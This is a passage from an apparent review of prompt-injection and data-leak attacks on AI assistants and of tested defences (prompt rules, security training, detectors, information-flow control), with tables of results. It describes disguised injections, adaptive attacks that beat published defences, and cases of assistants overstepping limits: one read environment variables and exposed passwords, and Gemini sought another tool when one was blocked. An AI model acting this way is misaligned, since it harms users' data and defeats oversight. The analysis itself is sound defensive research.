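Companies respond to these reports very differently. Willison credits the email service Superhuman with treating a leak of its users' mail as urgent and fixing it. Researchers found that the list of trusted image sources for Salesforce's sales assistant still included a web domain whose registration had lapsed. They bought the domain and received customer data there. Salesforce has since repaired the assistant.

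When the security firm Zenity Labs got the coding assistant Cursor to send out an access key, Cursor's makers replied that this was a known issue and advised users to connect only sources they trust. Google at first classed one leak in its coding tool Antigravity as intended behaviour. It later listed data theft through planted instructions among the known issues it was working to fix, so further reports earned no reward.

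The second attitude has some merit. If no model can be made immune, a vendor that logs each successful injection as a separate defect will never finish, and telling users what to connect may protect them better. But the advice to use only trusted sources does little to help someone whose assistant has to read strangers' mail, and usually only the vendor can close a channel that leaks data.

The attack on Cursor also used misleading framing. Models often refuse to steal an access key, so Zenity's planted text described the key as something harmless that a developer might need to look up. The model searched for it and sent it off. Similar disguises in *The Framing Gap* failed on the ChatGPT product, but Zenity's result shows that a disguise can work against a deployed product, at least one that gives the model broad access and few checks.

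### Attacks by criminals

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, August 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for indirect injection against AI agents. This is evidence of intent, but the tools may work no better than the ready-made attacks that current models mostly resist.

Planted instructions on a live web page would be stronger evidence, because they would show that somebody had made an attempt. Even so, the page could belong to a researcher or a prankster, and the instructions might be meant to obtain something other than data, such as a favourable product review. To establish that a leak took place, an investigator needs a trace of the private data leaving the system. This could come from the vendor's record of the assistant's web requests, or from the attacker's server log if the police seize it.

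The finders of EchoLeak, CoSnitch and ReLeak reported no known exploitation. The strength of that evidence depends on what the people who looked could see. A firm like Varonis or Cato cannot see most customers' traffic, whereas Microsoft runs the service and can search its records for the pattern of a known attack. Microsoft's confirmation that EchoLeak affected no customers, which Ravia relays, is therefore stronger evidence than Ravia's own statement that Aim knew of none. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* also cites Microsoft's disclosure.

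Victims have much less evidence of a leak. PromptArmor found that a user who reopened the conversation with Rovo saw sensible suggestions and no sign of the theft. Varonis writes that Copilot's request to the attacker's server looked like its request for any other page. A 2025 attack called ShadowLeak targeted a ChatGPT research agent connected to a user's Gmail account. It sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software would not necessarily have recorded anything. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, researchers reported ShadowLeak in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There is also no evidence that ShadowLeak had victims.

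A short calculation shows how much the chance of detection matters. Let a be the probability, before anyone checks, that criminals used a flaw, and d the probability that a check would reveal it if they had. If the check finds nothing and never raises a false alarm, the probability that they used it falls to

a × (1 − d) / (1 − a × d)

If the prior probability that a flaw was exploited is 10%, and a thorough search of the vendor's records would reveal nine attacks in ten, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1.1%. If the only check is that no customer has complained, and customers would notice one attack in five, the probability falls only to about 8.2%. These inputs are made up, but they show why "no known exploitation" should count for much more from a vendor that has searched its records than from somebody who has heard of no victims.

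### Leaks with no attacker

An assistant that reads more than its job requires can expose secrets even when no one encourages it to. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case from November 2026 in which a coding assistant couldn't find a configuration file during a routine code review. It then read all of the computer's environment variables and exposed live passwords. Environment variables are settings that programs share, and developers often keep passwords in them.

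The assistant was trying to finish its task. It had received no hostile instructions and, as far as the account shows, no misleading request. Willison describes a test of Antigravity in which Gemini did something similar, although there an attacker had asked for the secret. When one tool blocked access to a protected file, Gemini looked for another that could open it. Restricting a single tool does little when the model has another way to reach the same file and a reason to look for it.

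Udinmwen's case does not look like context drift either. The assistant had read whole configuration files in ten separate sessions, and the report attributes this to a lack of memory between sessions. Starting a new session limits some of the risks of long conversations, but here it would have erased any correction the developer had made. The phrase "I leaked secrets" in the title is the assistant's own admission. A model can overstate or understate what it did, so the developer would need the command log to know which passwords to change.

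Whether such an episode crosses a trust boundary depends on who can read the session. If only the developer sees it, the passwords have gone no further than the model's provider. But transcripts and settings are saved in folders that some people publish. The security firm Apiiro measured how often this happens with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. If a developer tells Claude Code to stop asking for permission to run a command, it saves the approved command in a settings file, including any password the command contains.

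Reed (2026) reports in *SecBlog Weekly 011* that in the first three days of November 2026, Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file on the public part of GitHub, a site where developers share code. Of these, 1,122 (1.1%) contained real secrets, 1,379 different ones in all. Older versions of the files, shared settings and saved transcripts brought the total number of secrets to 2,539. More than a third of the secrets gave direct access to a database. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the settings files and 1,160 as the number found elsewhere. Reed's version must be right, since 1,379 and 1,160 add up to 2,539.

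Apiiro did not try the passwords and keys, which would have been illegal without the owners' consent. It counted a secret as real if it either had a known format or appeared next to a public server's address, and an AI reviewer also classified it as real. One organisation that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key was live. Some of the other secrets may have expired, and the count would have missed secrets in unusual formats.

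The model played a small part in this leak. It proposed a command, a person approved it, the program stored it, and the person published the folder. Making the model more resistant to planted instructions would not have prevented the leak, but leaving secrets out of the saved file would have. The 1.1% is a share of published copies of the file, and most developers presumably never publish theirs, so the share of users who leaked something is lower.

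### Why disclosures don't show how common leaks are

Apiiro could calculate a percentage because it could count the harmless files as well as the harmful ones. The disclosures about Copilot, Rovo, Grok and Claude don't allow this, because researchers publish the attack that worked and seldom mention how many attempts failed or which assistants weren't vulnerable. Ravia explains in detail how EchoLeak worked, but not how often. Willison recounts that in August 2025 the researcher Johann Rehberger published a report a day on vulnerable AI tools. Those reports show that the weakness was widespread, but we can't infer from them what share of tools had it, because Rehberger chose what to test and what to publish.

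Counting disclosures is not a reliable way to tell which product is safest. Microsoft's assistants appear in this evidence more than any other vendor's. They may leak more easily, or researchers may test them more because many companies use them and finding a flaw in them brings recognition. A small vendor may have no disclosed leaks only because no researcher has tested its product. Vendors that class leaks as known issues will also have fewer recorded flaws than those that issue an advisory for each.

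Most of the finders also sell security products or work for firms that do. Ravia's report ends by recommending Aim's own protective software, and Varonis and Cato sell products in the same market. Microsoft fixed the flaws these firms reported, so the attacks were real, but the firms have a reason to choose alarming names and to describe what an attacker could have taken instead of what anyone took.

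The evidence is also uneven across the three routes to a leak. An injection leaves a planted text that somebody can find, and a vendor can repair the channel it used. Framing is harder to report as a flaw. If a bidder persuades the bakery's assistant that exchanging lowest prices is customary, no filter has failed and no address needs blocking. Varonis researchers, for example, found CoSnitch by asking Copilot a series of natural-sounding questions. Copilot kept explaining why a certain attack was impossible, and its explanations revealed the undocumented feature that made the attack possible. Varonis does not include Copilot's tendency to explain itself among the three vulnerabilities it lists.

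Context drift leaves the least evidence. If an assistant reveals the owner's lowest price in the sixty-first message of a friendly exchange, the bidder has no reason to complain and the owner may never find out. In the log, the leak looks like an ordinary answer to a question. Even an investigator who spotted it could not tell from the log whether the length of the conversation contributed to it. To test that, someone would have to ask the same model the last question many times, both with and without the sixty earlier messages.

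## Tests of defences that instruct, train or filter the model

Anyone who runs a boundary model can try to prevent leaks by instructing it more carefully, choosing one whose developer trained it to resist attacks, or having a second program screen what it reads. These defences are popular because they let the assistant keep its information and tools. The one in the bakery example would still have access to the price, the bidders' mail and its email tool. But each defence relies on a model, either the assistant or a smaller one, to recognise an attack.

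### Rules in the system prompt

A confidentiality rule takes only one sentence to write. The first rule that Rahman and Kim gave GPT-4o hardly affected how often it leaked, but a broader one stopped the leaks from the disguised pages (none in 120 trials, against 31.9% before). The broader rule listed ways of passing the token on, such as logging or encoding it, and also banned sending it out in any form. When they kept the list but removed the general ban, the model leaked in 39 of 80 trials (48.8%).

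The improvement came from the catch-all. Without it, the list was no better than the original rule and may have been worse, perhaps because the model treated anything not listed as allowed.

A total ban was easier to keep in this experiment than it would be in the bakery, because the agent didn't need the token for its task, while the bakery's assistant needs the price to do its job. Rahman and Kim also had no effective new disguise to test against the broad rule, since the ones they wrote had failed even under the weak rule, so the zero result covers only known disguises. Repeating a rule in a long session had small and uneven effects in the experiments on drift, and it doesn't help if the model treats the case as outside the rule.

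### Marking the untrusted text

Another approach is to show the model which text to distrust. The bank experiment tested two defences of this kind, delimiters (known as spotlighting) and repeating the user's request (prompt sandwiching), and neither had much effect on the larger set of tasks. Channel separation goes further by putting a fetched web page in a message with its own role, so the attacker's text never shares a message with the instructions.

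Rahman and Kim tested channel separation on Llama 3.1 8B. The disguised pages caused leaks in 21.2% of trials when everything was in one message and in 38.8% when the page had its own role. They attribute this 17.6-point difference to chance, because they say two identical runs differed by about 13 points. But those runs differed by 13 leaks in 160 trials, which is about 8 points. Separation may therefore have made this model leak more, although one run per condition can't settle it. It did not help, probably because nobody had trained the model to distrust the new role.

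### Training the model to rank its instructions

Developers can teach a model the order of authority among roles, known as the instruction hierarchy. They plant an instruction in the least trusted part of a training example and reward the model for doing the user's task anyway.

SecAlign does this with preference training. For each poisoned input, the trainers supply a good answer, y⁺, which does the user's task, and a bad answer, y⁻, which obeys the planted text. Let π be the probability that the model now gives to an answer, and π₀ the probability it gave before training. Training then minimises

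loss = −ln σ(β × Δ), where Δ = ln( π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺) ) − ln( π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻) )

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), and β is a constant that the trainers choose. Before training, Δ is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, Δ rises to ln 4, or about 1.39. With β = 1, the loss then falls to 0.22. A later version, Meta-SecAlign, combines this training with a separate role for untrusted data.

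SecAlign works well against the attacks it was built for. When Rahman and Kim planted a standard, crude injection, the undefended Llama obeyed it in 20 of 20 trials and the SecAlign version in none, which rules out a faulty installation. With the disguised pages, however, the SecAlign version leaked in 32.5% of trials. Its makers had trained it on text tasks, but here it was running an agent with tools, so the result is a failure to generalise rather than a failure on the tasks it was trained for.

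Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, found a similar weakness on a much larger scale. They compared planted instructions that had an unrelated goal, such as advertising a product, with ones that asked for something close to what the user wanted. In one example, the user wants a public announcement of a workshop without private contact details. An attacker might want the same announcement with the organiser's phone number added. The table gives the share of language tasks in which at least one of three fixed attempts succeeded.

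| Model | Unrelated goal | Nearly right answer with an error | Nearly right answer with something harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 3.2% | 36.7% | 18.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4% | 33.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4% | 19.2% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3% | 9.6% | 4.3% |

Training against planted instructions may teach a model mainly to reject a change of subject. That would explain both this table and the 32.5%, since the disguised pages presented the token as part of the job. The last column mixes disclosures with dangerous advice and other harms, so it is not a leak rate. The researchers also ran the commercial models with little or no reasoning, and they changed the attacker's goal along with the text. The results therefore don't show whether an attacker who wants one particular secret would gain by disguising the request this way.

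### Twelve published defences against adaptive attacks

All the attacks in that table were fixed in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted its attacks to each of twelve published defences. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. For most of the defences against injection, they used a search program. One model proposes a text, another rates how close it came to success, and the program bases new texts on the best so far. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

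Most of the papers that introduced these defences reported attack success rates near zero. Meta-SecAlign's reported rate was 2%, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the incoming text, and treats a failure to do so as a sign of attack. Its paper reported that it missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues evaded it every time. Their attacks also always succeeded against StruQ, an earlier training method from some of the same researchers as SecAlign. Two of the twelve defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are designed to stop jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers.

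The table covers the other seven defences, all tested on AgentDojo. Four are detectors. The last, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and reports an attack if the agent makes the same tool calls.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Useful work, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
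| None | 30% | 100% | 74.2% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75.3% | 47% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73.2% | 69% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 39.2% | 81% |
| PIGuard detector | 0% | 71% | 39.2% | 49% |
| Prompt Guard detector | 26% | 94% | 72.2% | 75% |
| Model Armor detector | 28% | 90% | 58.8% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 57.7% | 71% |

The results for GPT-5 Mini show most clearly why fixed attacks mislead. The fixed attack never succeeded against this model, with or without a defence, so a team testing a worthless defence on it would have measured an attack success rate of 0%. The search, however, succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

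A fixed test also makes a defence look stronger than it is when developers have trained the defence on the test's attacks or adjusted it until it stops them. A test with a weak adaptive attacker can do the same. In *AutoDojo*, the best earlier attack method beat a defence called DataFilter in 5.7% of cases, while a new method with the same budget beat it in 33.4%.

Nasr and colleagues write that defences based on prompting add no robustness, but Spotlighting cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, this difference is unlikely to be chance, though allowing the attack more queries might have closed it. Defences can also slow an attack. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the search typically needed 14 queries against Llama 3.3 70B and 37 against the Meta-SecAlign version of the same model. If each query has to be sent to the system under attack, its operator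 has more chances to notice.

In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search program could see the agent's responses and, for detectors, their confidence scores. A bidder sees neither. But anyone can download several of these detectors and rent most of the models, so a patient attacker can build a copy of the assistant and practise on that instead of the real target. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample resources because they wanted to know whether a defence can be broken, not what resources that requires. They also counted harmful actions, such as an email to an outsider, even when the action gave away no secret.

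The models in the table are from 2025, but newer models are also vulnerable. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, from November 2026, the most robust model resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the full budget.

### Training that grades each word

Preference training judges an answer as a whole. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) argue in *SecOPD* that this is its main weakness, because a model often does the user's task and then also obeys the planted text. Such an answer is neither wholly good nor wholly bad, and a single label doesn't identify which part the model should drop.

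Their method grades every token. The model in training answers a poisoned input. A frozen copy of the original model receives the same input without the planted text, and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer. The grade is

A = ln p(token, given the clean input) − ln q(token, given the poisoned input)

where p comes from the frozen copy and q from the model in training. Tokens that belong to the user's task are about as likely in both cases, so their grade is near zero. If a token appears only because of the planted text, p is much smaller than q, and the negative grade makes the model less likely to write it again.

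Peng and colleagues applied this method and two older ones to the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. For the adaptive test, they trained a separate attacking model against each version and allowed it ten tries per example.

| Training | Fixed attacks, text tasks | Adaptive attack, text tasks | Fixed attack, AgentDojo | Average useful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 26.7% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 5.5% | 88.5% |
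| One reward per answer | 15.0% | 61.2% | 0.7% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 4.7% | 88.1% |

Meta-SecAlign's AgentDojo score looks excellent, but an attacker trained against it succeeds almost as often as against no defence. This independently confirms what Nasr and colleagues found. The model with one reward per answer has the best AgentDojo score, but it also lost more useful work than any of the others.

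SecOPD's 9.0% is a large improvement and good evidence that training can help more than the 2025 results suggested. But it comes from text tasks in which the attacker wanted something unrelated to the user's request, such as an extra sentence on another subject. The test did not cover attacker goals close to the user's own, where Meta-SecAlign did much worse in the experiment by Gong and colleagues, and SecOPD's tests with tools used only a fixed attack. Peng and colleagues add that their method needs to know in advance which parts of the input are trusted, and that it does not address attackers who talk to the model directly, as a bidder in the bakery's chat window does.

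### Detectors and their false alarms

A detector scores each incoming text, and if the score exceeds a threshold, the software drops the text or stops the task. Much of a detector's appeal is that an operator can add one without changing the assistant. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless mail.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured both sides of that trade-off for fifteen detectors. To get outputs that were certainly harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, without any model or attacker. Individual detectors flagged between 0% and 93% of these outputs. PIGuard flagged 29.5% of them on AgentDojo, and would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks, since one flagged output is enough to stop a task. It gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a message confirming that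 a password had changed.

Liu then set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of harmless texts and counted how many injections the detector caught. BIPIA, in the last column, is an older benchmark of emails, tables and code that contain injections.

| Detector | Harmless tasks blocked at usual threshold, AgentDojo | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
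| Wolf Defender | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |

A buyer who relied on BIPIA scores would have chosen PIGuard, which catches almost nothing on AgentDojo at this threshold. PIGuard did well on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. Training helped when it used the kind of document the detector later had to screen, but seeing an attack's wording was not enough. PIGuard had also seen most of the attack texts that Liu used on τ-bench, but only as short prompts, and it caught 52.1% of those, compared with 55.8% of the ones it had never seen. The bakery's owner could test a detector on a few months of old mail before relying on it, to find at least its false alarms.

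These figures also show that part of PIGuard's apparent strength against the search attack by Nasr and colleagues came from blocking too readily. It held the attack's success rate to 71%, the best result in the Gemini column, but useful work fell from 74.2% to 39.2%. At its usual threshold, PIGuard caught about three-quarters of the injections in Liu's AgentDojo set and flagged a fifth of the harmless outputs there.

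Even a false-alarm rate of 1% can be a nuisance. If alarms are independent, an assistant that reads thirty texts for one task has a 26% chance of stopping for no reason (1 − 0.99³⁰). Suppose that one incoming text in a thousand is an attack and that the detector catches 82.2% of attacks. The share of alarms that are real is then

0.001 × 0.822 / (0.001 × 0.822 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 7.6%

About twelve in thirteen alarms would be false, and anyone who has to check them all will soon stop looking closely. Liu's detection rates are also upper bounds, because every attack came from a published benchmark.

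### Emails that only claim permission

Two studies seem to disagree about whether detectors can recognise a disguised attack. Rahman and Kim had GPT-4o-mini check pages for any instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 disguised pages and none of the clean ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard on their 4,200 pairs of emails and found both close to useless.

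They measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen bad text than to a randomly chosen good one. A perfect detector gets 1, and one that guesses gets 0.5. Prompt Guard 2 got 0.59. The older Prompt Guard got 0.43, so it gave the higher score to the email without the false claim slightly more often than to the one with it.

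The studies' results are compatible because their texts contain different evidence. However well a page's purpose is disguised, the page must still include an instruction to put the token somewhere, and a checker designed to look for that instruction can find it. The paired emails contain no such instruction. Both emails in a pair make the same request, but the bad one also claims that the assistant already has permission to reply. A detector given only the email cannot determine whether that claim is false, so a perfect score on this test would only show that the detector flags every claim of permission, true or not.

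Rahman and Kim call their checker's 100% result an upper bound because they wrote its instructions with these attacks in mind. A harder test would include legitimate pages with instructions to put a token into a request, as software documentation often has.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also used the paired emails to test SecAlign. The user asked either for a summary, which does not authorise the model to send an email, or for a reply. The table shows how often each model sent an email.

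| Model | Summary only, no claim | Summary only, false claim | Reply requested, no claim | Reply requested, claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign version | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign, the version trained for security, sent unauthorised emails far more often than the model it was based on, 88.2% of the time against 54.0% when the email contained a false claim. It was more likely to send an email with or without the claim, which raised its rate by 3.1 points and the original model's by 4.2. The higher rate is therefore not evidence that the training made the model more susceptible to false claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have assumed a simpler setting than their experiment, in which the system prompt lets the assistant act when appropriate, but they did not test this.

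They also gave both models 4,300 injections that people had written for the LLMail-Inject contest and asked for a summary with a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model sent an email, but the original Llama warned the user about 89.8% of the injections and the SecAlign version about only 54.6%. A model that has learned to ignore planted instructions may also leave them out of its report. Peng and colleagues acknowledge a related risk in their own method. It teaches the model to reason as if the planted text were absent, so a monitor that reads the reasoning for signs of an attack may find none. The missing warning would matter to the bakery's owner because a bidder whose first attempt fails unnoticed can try again.

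## Tests of defences placed outside the model

The software around the bakery's assistant can protect the owner's lowest price by keeping it out of the model's context, limiting where the model sends messages, or holding each letter until somebody approves it. If they are set up correctly, most of these controls work even when a trick in a bidder's mail has completely fooled the model. They also tend to stop some letters the owner wants to send.

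### Giving the model less to reveal

A model can't reveal data it never received. Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, built an assistant on this principle. One model, the minimiser, reads the user's task and all the user's data, and selects what the task requires. It finishes before an outsider has written anything, so the outsider can't influence the selection. A second model, which receives only the selected data, then talks to the outsider. If the outsider needs more, the software asks the user.

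The researchers tested the design on invented people with details such as age, diet and medication, and on tasks such as booking a restaurant table. The outsider asked for one detail, either plainly or with made-up circumstances that seemed to justify the request. For comparison, they also tested an ordinary assistant that had all the data and was told to share only what the task needed. In the table, "kept private" is the share of details that the assistant rightly withheld, and "shared" is the share of necessary details that it supplied when asked plainly.

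| Model | Kept private, ordinary, plain request | Kept private, ordinary, made-up circumstances | Kept private, AirGapAgent, made-up circumstances | Shared, ordinary | Shared, AirGapAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 88.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 92.0% | 74.1% | 65.5% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 86.8% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 83.2% |

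These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may be harder to fool. That matters less for AirGapAgent, which protects data mainly by withholding it. Its protection depends on the minimiser's judgement, since the outsider can still extract any detail the minimiser wrongly passes on. On a larger and harder set of questions, the minimiser held back about 90% of the details that it should have.

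When the assistant answered in its own words instead of choosing from a list, AirGapAgent's privacy score on that set fell to 84.2%, but some of the apparent leaks were not real. The minimiser always withheld whether a person had pets, yet the score for that detail was only 30%, because only a refusal counted as correct and a wrong guess counted against the assistant.

A vague task weakens the protection much more. When the researchers gave the minimiser only the general area of the task, such as "recommendations", average privacy under plain requests dropped from 96.8% to 68.6%. For film recommendations it dropped from 95.7% to 50.0%. An owner who tells her assistant to "deal with the sale" should expect less protection than one who asks it to arrange a viewing. If the task is to turn away hopeless offers, even a perfect minimiser would pass on her lowest price, because the task requires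 it.

### Limiting the destinations

An operator can also have the software block messages to any destination that is not on a list of permitted addresses. *The Framing Gap* reports that such a list reduced leaks to 0%. Rahman and Kim point out that this result follows from their definition of a leak, which is a token sent to an address the list forbids. The check ignores the message's content, so rewording the request cannot get around it. However, it also blocks legitimate messages to addresses mistakenly left off the list.

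An approved list doesn't stop leaks through the destinations on it. EchoLeak got data out of Microsoft's assistant through a service on the approved list. The problem is more basic for the bakery, because its assistant has to write to bidders and their addresses must therefore be on the list. The list would then let through a letter telling any of them the lowest price, and would protect the price only from people the assistant never needs to contact.

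Rahman and Kim also tried a guard that reads each outgoing message and looks for the token. It hardly helped against attackers who took it into account. GPT-4o leaked in 50.0% of trials with the guard and 56.7% without it. An improved version stopped every evasion its makers had prepared for, but against evasions they had held back, the leak rate was 33.3%, the same as with no guard. Such a guard has the same weakness as a detector for incoming mail, because it has to recognise something an attacker can change.

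### Separating the reader from the secrets

In 2023, Willison proposed dividing the work between two models. A planner decides which tools to use and never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined reader processes that text but has no tools. An attacker's page therefore reaches only the reader, which has no secrets to leak if the software also keeps them out of its input.

Rahman and Kim built a simple version of the split with Llama 3.1 8B. Disguised pages caused leaks in 21.2% of trials when one model did everything, and in none of 80 trials with the split. The assistant still produced an adequate summary in nine of ten runs on clean pages. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 98%, and summarising is an easy case because the planner doesn't need to know what the page says. A planner that holds a secret can also misuse it without an attacker's help,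 and the paper mentions one leak in a hundred trials on the planner's side, although it reports none in its main results.

This split is the core of CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and others published in 2025. CaMeL adds an interpreter, a program that runs the plan and checks what each value may be used for. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that the plan in CaMeL cannot depend on what the tools return, so planted text can't add a step to it. When the labels and rules are correct, only tool calls that satisfy the policy run. The paper reports that systems like CaMeL can reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. Rahman and Kim's result of zero applies to their simple split, not to CaMeL.

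In the bakery, a split would work well for questions about the lease. The planner could have the reader answer a bidder's mail from a public fact sheet, then send the answer without reading it. The answer might be wrong or silly, but it couldn't contain the lowest price. Deciding whether an offer is high enough is harder, because it requires comparing the bidder's figure with the secret one.

### Labels that follow the data

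Information-flow control makes it possible to combine data from both sides and still control where the result goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that list the people who may read an item. An output takes the strictest label that its inputs imply, so only people on every input's list may read it:

readers(output) = readers(input 1) ∩ readers(input 2) ∩ …

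Ordinary code then permits sending only if every recipient is on the resulting list. The bakery's labels might look like this.

| Item | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Viewing times | Anyone |
| A bidder's mail | The owner, her accountant and that bidder |
| The lowest price | The owner and her accountant |

Suppose the bidder writes that the owner has agreed to exchange lowest prices. The assistant treats this as true and drafts a letter containing the figure of 400,000 euros. The code blocks the letter because the draft draws on both his mail and the price note, and only the owner and her accountant are on both lists. The bidder's explanation is not an input to the code's check, so a more convincing one would have made no difference.

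The same rule can block a harmless letter. The next day the bidder asks when he can see the ovens, and the assistant drafts a letter offering him Saturday at ten. The code blocks it because the price note is still in the assistant's context. Software can't reliably determine which parts of a context influenced a model's output, so the code treats the letter as if all of them did.

| Draft | Text in the context | Who may read the draft | Recipient | Result |
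|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the lowest price | Bidder's mail, price note | Owner, accountant | Bidder | Blocked, a leak prevented |
| Offers a viewing on Saturday | Bidder's mail, viewing times, price note | Owner, accountant | Bidder | Blocked by mistake |
| Offers a viewing on Saturday | Bidder's mail, viewing times | Owner, accountant, bidder | Bidder | Sent |
| Gives the lowest price | Price note | Owner, accountant | Accountant | Sent |

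One remedy, shown in the third row, is to load the note only when the task needs it. FIDES, a system built by Costa and colleagues, offers a more flexible one. It stores an item with a stricter label under a placeholder name, which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing the content.

Neither remedy helps with the letter refusing the 390,000-euro offer, because the assistant can't judge the offer without the price. The strict label is correct, since the refusal reveals something about the price. The owner wants to send the letter anyway, so she has to declassify that small amount of information.

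She could do this by approving each refusal herself. Or she could decide beforehand that bidders may learn a yes or no answer, and have a small program compare every offer with the price and give the assistant only that answer. The code would allow letters based on the answer and still block letters based on the note. FIDES supports such rules because its labels can also record the form of a result, such as a yes or no instead of free text. The program would also have to limit the number of offers per bidder, since each answer narrows down the price.

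### What FIDES stopped and what it cost

FIDES also labels each item as trusted or untrusted. Anything that draws on untrusted text becomes untrusted, and the code then blocks consequential actions, such as a bank transfer. Rules can combine this label with the reader lists.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, using a fixed attack. There were 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off. With the rules on, no injections succeeded against FIDES or against an ordinary agent under the same kind of rules. The rules therefore provide the guarantee, and the placeholders mainly let the agent keep doing useful work.

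AgentDojo's software recorded three successful attacks against the full system, but the researchers inspected them and decided that none was a real injection. Across all the systems they tested, the cases they discounted included actions that the rules allow, such as sending a Slack message that contained no link and revealed nothing confidential. Their count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules, though an account's owner might still dislike some of the actions the rules allow.

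The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but someone setting up a real mailbox has no list of future attacks. The guarantee covers only direct flows of data, so an observer may still infer something from the assistant's decisions, such as the order in which it calls tools. Claude leaked a user's name in a similar way, through its choice of links. To prevent such inferences, the system would have to forbid nearly every visible action after the assistant had read a secret.

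The table gives the share of AgentDojo's user tasks that the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent, with rules | FIDES, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Bank | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, but its completion rate was about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no rules. Part of this loss occurred because GPT-4o often mixed up the placeholders. With the reasoning model o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Current models are much better at using tools than either of these, so the loss today may well be smaller.

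### A model that decides what to release

Fixed rules for declassification work if the owner can say in advance what bidders may learn. FlowSeal, which Shim and colleagues published in September 2026, instead has a model decide what may be disclosed. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing message, and a separate model compares drafts addressed to unknown recipients with the protected records.

With FlowSeal, between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked across eight attacks, including the disguised requests that had defeated strict written rules. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks. The best of the other defences, a looser set of written rules, completed 75.9% but leaked 31.8% of items under the collaboration disguise. In the small test on real Gmail and Notion accounts, FlowSeal reduced leaks under the omission disguise from 34.7% to zero.

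Shim and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the system. The leak rates below are for the collaboration disguise.

| Set-up | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict written rules alone | 52.2% | 44.7% |
| Full FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No interception of messages | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checking model replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checking model replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

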